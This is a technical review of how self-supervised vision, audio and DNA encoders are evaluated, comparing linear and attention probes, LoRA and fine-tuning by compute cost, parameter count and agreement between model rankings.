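Many heads can share each encoder pass, even with fresh random crops. The linear evaluation in *DINOv2* (2023) trains 52 linear heads, one for each combination of 13 learning rates and four choices of input vector. Even if every head used a vector five times the normal width, together they would add only about 1% to the operations of a ViT-B forward pass.

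Lowe and colleagues trained 100 heads this way, with 25 settings for each of two linear and two attention probes. The search took 7 to 9 hours on one or two L40S GPUs, while pretraining one of their own ViT-B encoders took 179 GPU-hours on the faster H100. For a ResNet-50, *Neural Collapse by Design* puts even a single linear probe, trained for 90 epochs with random crops, at about 24 GPU-hours, compared with about 200 for pretraining.

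Full fine-tuning can't share the encoder this way, because each setting produces a different encoder. It also needs a backward pass, which computes how every weight should change. As a rule of thumb, a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so each training image needs the compute of about three forward passes per epoch instead of one.

The table gives the estimated compute for each test on a ViT-B, in forward passes per training image. The estimates assume that a search trains all its probes side by side on the same crops, and that partial fine-tuning shares the 11 frozen blocks between settings.

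| Test | One setting | 25 settings |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on stored vectors | 1 | 1 |
| Linear probe, 90 epochs with random crops | 90 | 90 |
| 3 × 3 convolutional probe, 90 epochs with random crops | 94 | 179 |
| Partial fine-tuning of the last block, 100 epochs | 117 | 717 |
| Full fine-tuning, 100 epochs | 300 | 7,500 |

For a single setting, fine-tuning takes only about three times as much compute as a linear probe with random crops. The difference becomes large when researchers search for good settings, which affects how well they can tune each test. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, a 2026 paper on probing language models, tried about 100 probe configurations per data set and calls a search of that size prohibitive for fine-tuning models with billions of weights.

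The table also shows that sharing the encoder saves less computation when the heads are larger. Training 25 of these convolutional heads takes about as much computation as the encoder's forward pass, so the search takes about twice as much as training one head.

Fine-tuning also needs more memory. The GPU has to keep the intermediate results of every trained block for the backward pass, whereas it can discard those of a frozen encoder as it goes.

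### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lies between probing and full fine-tuning. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and adds the product of two narrow matrices, so the layer uses

W + BA

and training changes only A and B. If W has 768 × 768 weights and the rank is r, then B is 768 × r and A is r × 768, which makes 1,536r trained weights. At rank 16 that is 24,576, or about 4% of the size of W. The method assumes that a new task needs only a simple change to each matrix, one that a low-rank product can express.

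Adapting four such matrices in each of a ViT-B's 12 blocks at rank 16 takes 1.18 million weights. A linear classifier brings the total to 1.95 million, the same as the best LoRA configuration in *Attention, Please!*. Psomas and colleagues tried more than 40 LoRA variants on an MAE ViT-B, varying the rank, the matrices and the blocks. The table compares the best of them with probes on ImageNet. The fine-tuned score comes from He and colleagues' recipe.

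| Trained part | Trained weights | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.77 million | 67.7 |
| Attention head with a 384-number output | 0.75 million | 74.9 |
| Attention head with a 768-number output | 1.38 million | 75.6 |
| LoRA in all blocks | 1.95 million | 76.7 |
| LoRA in all blocks and a small attention head | 0.25 million | 72.0 |
| LoRA in all blocks and a larger attention head | 0.85 million | 77.0 |
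| Full fine-tuning | 87 million | 83.6 |

An attention head is more accurate than LoRA when few weights are trained. The head reached 74.9% with 750,000 weights, while LoRA in a single block needed about 1.2 million to match it. LoRA in all blocks did better than any attention head alone, and combining LoRA with an attention head reached 77.0% with 850,000 weights. The combination's 0.3-point lead over LoRA alone is within sampling error, so its advantage is that it needs fewer than half as many weights.

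LoRA in all blocks trains about 2% as many weights as full fine-tuning, but it saves only roughly a third of the computation per image. Although the backward pass can skip the gradients of the frozen weights, it still has to go through the whole encoder. The encoder's output also changes during training, so its features can't be computed once and reused. An attention head on a frozen encoder therefore takes far less compute to train than LoRA, even when the two have the same number of weights.

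LoRA also changes the representation being tested. Psomas and colleagues trained a head or a LoRA adaptation on one data set and then ran a k-NN test on another. After training on car models, the attention head's vectors scored 51.7% on ImageNet and the LoRA encoder's scored 45.8%, slightly below the original frozen encoder's 46.1%. On cars, the data set used for training, LoRA scored 75.4% and the attention head 70.0%. The attention head scored higher in five of the six combinations of different training and test sets. As with full fine-tuning, a LoRA score therefore reflects how well an encoder adapts more than what its frozen vectors contain.

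### Why parameter counts mislead

A head's parameter count is only a rough guide to its capacity, meaning the range of functions it can learn. *Attention, Please!* includes three heads with about 1.36 million weights each, all trained on the same frozen MAE ViT-B:

- A plain patch average followed by a value projection and a classifier scored 68.0%.
- A single weighted average, with a small non-linear network computing the weights, scored 72.3%.
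- An attention head with 12 queries scored 75.1%.

The value projection of the plain-average head merges into the classifier, so its 589,824 weights add no capacity.

Adding the redundant key projection of a standard attention head to the version with 12 weightings brings it to 1.95 million weights without raising its accuracy. Deepening the non-linear network of the single-average head also brings that head to 1.95 million weights, but its accuracy reaches only 72.8%.

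A smaller head can beat a larger one. An attention head with 48 queries and an output of only 96 numbers has 36,864 weights in its queries, 73,728 in its value projection and 97,000 in its classifier, or about 208,000 in total. That is roughly a quarter of the linear probe's count, yet the attention head scored 70.3% against the linear probe's 67.7%. Its classifier is more restricted than the linear probe's, but the head can give more weight to the patches that matter.

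A linear probe can memorize a small labelled data set but not one as large as ImageNet. With 768 input features, it can fit any labels, even wrong ones, for up to 769 images, unless their feature vectors happen to satisfy an exact linear relation.

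## Do the tests rank models the same way?

Researchers mostly use test scores to choose between encoders, so it matters more that a test ranks encoders in the same order as their performance in later use than that the scores are at the same level. If linear probing scored every encoder exactly 16 points below fine-tuning, researchers could still use it to pick the best one to fine-tune.

### Measuring the agreement between two rankings

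Spearman's rank correlation compares models' positions in two rankings, not their scores. The table shows invented scores for five encoders.

| Encoder | Linear probe (%) | Rank | Fine-tuned (%) | Rank | Difference d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 77 | 1 | 83.0 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 75 | 2 | 82.5 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 72 | 3 | 84.0 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 68 | 4 | 83.6 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 60 | 5 | 82.0 | 5 | 0 |

For n models, the coefficient is

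ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here the squared differences add up to 16, so ρ = 1 − 96/120 = 0.2. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Someone choosing by linear score would pick encoder A, which ranks only third after fine-tuning.

If two neighbours swap places and the rest agree, ρ is 0.9. If the first and last swap, it is −0.6.

Swapping two models 0.1 points apart lowers the rank correlation coefficient as much as swapping two models 10 points apart. When the models score nearly the same, noise can reorder them and produce a low coefficient even if both tests are sound. When the models differ widely, a high coefficient is easy to get and is weak evidence that a test can separate two good encoders.

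Some studies use Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that both tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the example, the tests agree on six of the ten pairs and disagree on four, so τ is 0.2, which equals ρ only by coincidence. For the same data, τ is usually closer to zero than ρ, so values of the two shouldn't be compared directly.

### Twenty-six models on eleven data sets

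In *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, Marks, Knott and colleagues compared rankings of 26 ResNet-50 and ViT-B models pretrained on ImageNet-1K. An earlier study by Lee and colleagues had covered seven models. Marks, Knott and colleagues scored each model on ImageNet with k-NN, a linear probe, and fine-tuning on 100%, 10% or 1% of the labels. They then ran k-NN, linear probing and fine-tuning on eleven other data sets and checked which ImageNet score best predicted the ranking there. They used the same recipe for every model within each test.

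On ImageNet the tests mostly agreed. Linear probing and k-NN ranked the models almost identically (rank correlation 0.99) once the features were normalized. The average rank correlation with the other tests was 0.91 for fine-tuning on 10% of the labels, 0.90 for linear probing and only 0.79 for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning probably agrees less because it brings most models to similar scores, so noise can more easily change their order.

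ImageNet scores agreed less closely with results on the other data sets. Linear probing predicted those results best on average (0.85), followed by k-NN (0.84). With 26 models, a single coefficient of 0.85 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.69 to 0.93, so a difference of 0.01 is too small to show that linear probing is the better predictor.

This average also favours frozen tests. It covers three later uses of an encoder (k-NN, linear probing and fine-tuning on the new data), and two of the three keep the encoder frozen. The results look different for each use:

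- **Using the encoder frozen.** When the new data set had different categories from ImageNet, the k-NN ranking there had a correlation of 0.96 with ImageNet k-NN, 0.95 with the ImageNet linear probe and 0.62 with full fine-tuning on ImageNet.
- **Fine-tuning on the new data.** Fine-tuning on 10% of the ImageNet labels was the best predictor. Full fine-tuning on ImageNet was a weaker guide than the frozen tests, with a correlation of 0.73 for new categories and 0.61 for new image styles such as drawings.

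Full fine-tuning results on one data set are surprisingly poor predictors of fine-tuning results on another. Marks and colleagues suggest that the number of training steps is part of the reason. The other data sets are smaller than ImageNet, so fine-tuning on them takes about as many steps as fine-tuning on a fraction of ImageNet. With few steps, the model depends more on what it learned in pretraining.

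Feature scale may also contribute. The probes normalized the encoder's output before classifying it, but fine-tuning did not. Adding batch normalization before the classifier in fine-tuning improved the masked method MaskFeat a lot on small data sets and little on large ones. Only long training can correct badly scaled features, so fine-tuned rankings on small data sets partly reflect how well scaled the encoders' outputs are.

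ImageNet rankings carried over about as well to fine distinctions, such as species, as to coarse ones, but less well to images in a different style. Accuracy carried over poorly. On the CUB bird photographs, for example, models could score far below their ImageNet accuracy while keeping a similar order. Several models with almost the same fine-tuned score on ImageNet also had very different scores after fine-tuning on another data set.

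The study covers only image classification, so it doesn't show which test predicts results on segmentation or depth estimation, where frozen encoders can rank differently than they do on classification. It includes only two architectures. Using one recipe for every model makes the tests comparable but may suit some models better than others. The study also divides data sets only into ImageNet and everything else, without measuring how much each one differs from ImageNet.

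### Architecture or pretraining method

Kaiming He and colleagues attributed MAE's large gap between linear and fine-tuned scores to strong but non-linear features. Some later papers on masked models dropped the linear probe. Marks and colleagues dispute this explanation and attribute the gap mainly to architecture. They fitted a regression line to the fine-tuned and linear ImageNet accuracies of 26 models. The ViTs all lay above the line, meaning that they did better after fine-tuning than their linear scores would suggest. DINO and MoCo v3 lay below the line as ResNets and above it as ViTs.

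This shows that architecture affects the gap, but the pretraining method may also affect it, because both methods in the controlled comparison are joint-embedding methods and the masked models in the study are ViTs. We can separate the two effects by holding the architecture fixed. *Attention, Please!* lists both scores for five methods, each used to pretrain a ViT-B with 16-pixel patches on ImageNet-1K. It takes the fine-tuned scores from the original papers.

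| Method | k-NN | Linear probe | Attention probe | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned minus linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiTv2 | 74.8 | 79.0 | 81.7 | 85.0 | 6.0 |
| iBOT | 77.0 | 78.7 | 79.2 | 84.0 | 5.3 |
| DINO | 76.1 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 82.8 | 5.5 |
| MAE | 46.1 | 67.7 | 75.6 | 83.6 | 15.9 |
| SimMIM | 15.1 | 51.5 | 65.1 | 83.8 | 32.3 |

The gap ranges from 5 to 32 points within one architecture, so the pretraining method clearly matters. It is largest for the two methods that reconstruct pixels. BEiTv2, a masked method that predicts discrete codes, has about the same gap as DINO. The gap may therefore depend more on what a masked model predicts than on whether a model uses masking.

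The rank correlation with the fine-tuned scores is 0.6 for the linear probe, 0.6 for the attention probe and 0.1 for k-NN. Five models are too few for a reliable coefficient, and the fine-tuned scores of iBOT, SimMIM and MAE are within 0.4 points of one another.

### An older study with a different answer

Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues at Google reached a much less favourable conclusion about linear probes in *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019). They compared 18 methods on 19 tasks, with 1,000 labelled images per task. One method trained a model from scratch, and the others pretrained on ImageNet, some with its labels. The tasks fell into three groups: ordinary photographs, specialized images such as satellite and medical ones, and tests of spatial structure, such as counting objects or estimating distances.

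For each task, Zhai and colleagues calculated Kendall's τ between the linear and fine-tuned rankings. It was low on many tasks, particularly in the specialized and structural groups. They describe two cases where the choice of test changes the conclusion:

- **An image generator against self-supervised methods.** Cond-BigGAN was trained to generate images, and its discriminator, the part that tells real images from generated ones, served as the encoder. With a linear probe it averaged 43.3%, ahead of two encoders trained on puzzles made from image patches. After fine-tuning, both of those encoders were well ahead of it.
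- **Fewer labels in pretraining.** Encoders pretrained with 10% of the ImageNet labels and an extra self-supervised task came within 1–2 points of one pretrained with all the labels after fine-tuning. With a linear probe, they were 4–5 points behind.

Linear probing also gave lower accuracy than fine-tuning overall. The encoder pretrained with all the labels averaged 65.6% after fine-tuning and 57.3% with a linear probe, even though 1,000 images is a small number for fine-tuning.

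Zhai and colleagues compared linear and fine-tuned scores on the same small task, while Marks and colleagues used ImageNet scores to predict average results on other data sets. The two studies also used different tasks. Those in the 2024 study all involve recognizing what is in a picture, which is close to what an ImageNet probe tests. Counting objects or estimating a camera angle needs information that an encoder may hold in a form a linear layer can't use. Ranking models by linear probing therefore seems fairly dependable for recognition tasks and much less so for spatial ones.

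According to Marks and colleagues, Newell and Deng found in 2020 that linear probing scores didn't correlate with fine-tuning scores.

### Two conflicting results on masked autoencoders

Published findings on MAE seem to conflict. He et al. found that linear and fine-tuned scores follow different trends and called them largely uncorrelated. Bisulco et al. found nearly identical trends for the two tests when they varied the patch size, masking ratio and number of blocks.

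He and colleagues list both scores for 19 versions of MAE pretraining on a ViT-L, apart from their masking-ratio experiment. The rank correlation across these versions is about 0.35, which is weak but positive. It depends strongly on what the versions change:

| Versions compared | Number | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 19 | 0.35 |
| Default and different decoder sizes | 9 | −0.30 |
| Default and all other changes | 11 | 0.66 |

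Most of the disagreement between linear probing and fine-tuning comes from changes to the decoder. Enlarging it generally raises the linear score, but the largest decoders have slightly lower fine-tuned scores. The fine-tuned scores of the nine decoder versions all lie between 84.3% and 84.9%, so much of their order could be noise. The two tests agree fairly well on the other changes, including those to the masking pattern, the reconstruction target and the augmentation.

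Bisulco and colleagues worked at a much smaller scale. They trained MAEs with a width of 192, a quarter of a ViT-B's, for 2,000 epochs on CIFAR-10. Three differences help to explain why they saw the tests agree:

- **They changed the encoder itself.** Adding encoder blocks or using smaller patches gives the encoder more capacity or more detailed input, which tends to raise every score. He and colleagues kept the encoder's architecture fixed in their comparisons and changed only how they pretrained it.
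- **Pretraining mattered more.** The same networks reached only about 83–84% on CIFAR-10 when trained from scratch, compared with about 95.5% for the best fine-tuned MAE. On ImageNet, pretraining raised the ViT-L by only 2.4 points. The more a fine-tuned score depends on pretraining, the more it can reflect the quality of the pretrained encoder.
- **The frozen blocks were nearly good enough.** Fine-tuning only the last block came within 2 points of fine-tuning them all, compared with a gap of 3.9 points for the ViT-L on ImageNet.

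They also base their claim on comparing the shapes of plotted curves, not on a correlation coefficient. Even in their results, the two tests responded somewhat differently to decoder depth. The linear score was best with two to four decoder blocks, while a model with a single block reached 95.26% after fine-tuning, only 0.30 points below the best model. He and colleagues found something similar.

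The two results are therefore compatible. Linear and fine-tuned scores tend to rise and fall together when a change makes the encoder much better or worse, but they diverge when a change mainly affects the last encoder blocks, which fine-tuning can repair.

### Do gains between MAE variants survive a change of test?

Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues evaluated the same MAE encoders with k-NN, linear probes, small non-linear networks and full fine-tuning. Their three methods of growing an MAE during pretraining differ in which four blocks they copy at each step. Stacking copies the last four, MIDAS copies a group near the middle, and LIDAS copies the four at the exact centre. The table shows top-1 accuracy on ImageNet for a ViT-H, with each score from a single run.

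| Pretraining | Method | k-NN | Linear | One hidden layer | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 160 epochs | Ordinary | 36.59 | 66.39 | 66.88 | 84.64 |
| | Stacking | 37.99 | 66.16 | 64.92 | 85.14 |
| | MIDAS | 33.83 | 65.86 | 66.18 | 84.39 |
| | LIDAS | 34.60 | 68.10 | 68.00 | 84.91 |
| About 1,600 epochs | Ordinary | 31.06 | 75.12 | 74.38 | 86.79 |
| | Stacking | 31.90 | 72.40 | 71.66 | 86.81 |
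| | MIDAS | 40.28 | 76.53 | 76.05 | 86.80 |
| | LIDAS | 44.59 | 78.03 | 77.70 | 86.84 |

After long pretraining, the gaps between the encoders were similar whichever head was used, but they nearly disappeared after fine-tuning. LIDAS led the ordinary MAE by 2.9 points with a linear probe, 3.3 points with one hidden layer and 2.9 points with two. After fine-tuning, its lead was 0.05 points. Stacking trailed the ordinary MAE by 2.5 to 2.7 points with all three heads and was level with it after fine-tuning.

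When pretraining was short, Stacking kept part of its lead after fine-tuning. On a ViT-L pretrained for 160 epochs, it led by 3.4 points with a linear probe, 2.9 and 2.8 points with the non-linear heads, and 1.5 points after fine-tuning. After 1,600 epochs, it led by about 1 point with each head on the frozen encoder but was 0.1 points behind after fine-tuning. Longer pretraining probably brings both encoders close to the best score this fine-tuning recipe can reach.

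The ranking appears to change in the ViT-H results after 160 epochs. LIDAS was best and Stacking third with the linear probe, but Stacking was best after fine-tuning. Its lead over the ordinary MAE was 0.5 points, about the smallest difference that can be reliably detected with 50,000 test images.

k-NN gave a different picture from the linear probe. Pretraining the ordinary ViT-H ten times longer lowered its k-NN score from 36.59% to 31.06%, while its linear score rose by almost 9 points. On the ViT-L, spreading the growth over all 1,600 epochs gave a k-NN score of 57.97%, compared with 51.86% when the network reached its full depth early. With a linear probe, the order reversed, at 75.14% and 76.40%.

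These reversals seem to conflict with the 0.99 correlation that Marks and colleagues found between k-NN and linear probing. The difference may come partly from the normalization Marks and colleagues used, which stops a few large features from dominating the distances between images. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues also gave k-NN only the class token, while their linear probe received the average of the patch tokens as well. Their encoders are variants of a single method, so they are much more alike than the 26 models that Marks and colleagues compared.

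### When an attention probe changes the order

An attention probe helps masked models most, so it can move them past models that scored higher with a linear probe. In *Attention, Please!*, MAE overtakes BYOL and CAPI overtakes CLIP.

| Encoder | k-NN | Linear probe | Attention probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE ViT-B | 46.1 | 67.7 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| BYOL ResNet-50 | 64.8 | 74.3 | 75.1 | 77.7 |
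| CAPI ViT-L | 76.7 | 81.5 | 83.6 | – |
| CLIP ViT-L | 77.2 | 82.3 | 83.4 | – |

MAE moves from 6.6 points behind BYOL to 0.5 points ahead, which is a large change, although the final lead is barely more than sampling error. CAPI leads CLIP by only 0.2 points, so it is safer to say CAPI caught up.

MAE and BYOL also differ in architecture, and MAE's ViT-B has more than three times as many weights as BYOL's ResNet-50. *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?* (2026) allows for such differences by giving each encoder a control with the same architecture but no pretraining. He and colleagues' ViT-B reached 82.3% from scratch, 4.6 points above the fine-tuned BYOL model. Most of MAE's fine-tuned lead over BYOL therefore comes from the architecture and training recipe rather than from better pretraining.

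Such changes in rank are also fairly rare. Across all 19 encoders with both scores in *Attention, Please!*, the rankings by linear and attention probe correlate at 0.98. The linear scores range from 32.7% to 86.6%, so most pairs of encoders are too far apart for the choice of probe to reverse their order. This suggests that either probe can identify a bad encoder, but the high correlation is little help in choosing between two similar ones.

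### Sound encoders change places

The ranking reverses more clearly for sound encoders. In *BAT*, Ghaffari, Rauch and colleagues (2026) tested four encoders on AudioSet, a collection of ten-second clips labelled with the sounds they contain. BEATs and EAT are masked models. SSLAM starts from EAT's weights and is trained further on mixtures of sounds. BAT, the team's own model, uses a revised version of EAT's method.

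They also introduced the convex gated probe, which extends the prototype head to every layer of the frozen encoder. It learns one softmax weight per layer and uses these weights to average the layers' tokens before comparing them with 10,000 prototypes. For each prototype, it keeps the lowest similarity over the patches as well as the highest, along with the similarity to the class token, so the linear classifier receives 30,000 numbers.

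The table gives mean average precision, in percent, on the full AudioSet training set of nearly two million clips. The prototype probe uses only the last layer.

| Encoder | Linear probe | Prototype probe | Convex gated probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEATs | 31.40 | 37.73 | 41.89 | 47.02 |
| BAT | 31.19 | 42.94 | 45.03 | 48.85 |
| EAT | 27.30 | 39.08 | 42.98 | 47.84 |
| SSLAM | 26.96 | 38.53 | 42.75 | 47.82 |

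BEATs ranks first with the linear probe and last after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between the two tests is −0.2. The prototype and gated probes rank the models in the same order as fine-tuning, although the fine-tuned scores of EAT and SSLAM differ by only 0.02 points.

The agreement could come partly from the size of the gated probe. Its classifier has 30,000 weights per sound class, so it can learn a lot from two million labelled clips. But the models ranked in the same order when the probe was trained on only about 20,000 of them.

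The gated probe doesn't always rank models the way fine-tuning does. On short recordings of spoken words, BEATs ranked second with fine-tuning, first with the linear probe and last with the gated probe. Here the linear ranking was closer to the fine-tuned one (0.6) than the gated ranking was (0.2). All four encoders scored between 97.9% and 98.9% with the gated probe, so small differences decided their order.

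Ghaffari and colleagues also used the gated probe to test each change while designing BAT, which gives BAT an advantage on that test. This doesn't affect the order of the other three encoders.

Their results also show that differences in published fine-tuned scores can reflect the training recipe more than the encoder. In the original papers, SSLAM scored 50.2% on AudioSet and EAT scored 48.6%. When Ghaffari and colleagues fine-tuned the released weights with the published procedures, they got 47.69% for SSLAM and 47.61% for EAT. EAT had a higher mean average precision than SSLAM with the linear, prototype and gated probes. The improvement credited to SSLAM's extra pretraining may therefore come from the fine-tuning set-up.

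### Changing only the classifier

Replacing a linear classifier with a small non-linear one changes model rankings much less than switching from a frozen model to fine-tuning. *GENEB* (2026) compares the two classifiers on 11 models of DNA sequences and 13 tasks. Across the 143 combinations of model and task, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.964. That figure is partly inflated because an easy task gives high scores with either classifier. Averaging each model's scores across tasks removes this effect, and the correlation was still 0.973.

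The non-linear classifier raised the average score by only 0.011 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The largest gain was 0.052, for HyenaDNA, a model that doesn't use attention. The two rankings agreed strongly in 12 of the 13 tasks. In the other, a regulatory DNA task, the correlation was negative, but the models scored so similarly that their order was due to noise. *GENEB* doesn't test whether the rankings hold after fine-tuning.

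A large lead can also survive a change of recipe within the same kind of test. Lowe and colleagues compared I-JEPA with Bootleg, their masked method that predicts the vectors in a network's hidden layers. To check that their linear probe hadn't favoured Bootleg, they repeated the comparison with I-JEPA's recipe. Bootleg still led, by 12.5 points for ViT-S, 7.4 for ViT-B and 9.0 for ViT-L. The same change of recipe had reversed the order of MAE and data2vec 2.0, whose linear scores were less than three points apart.
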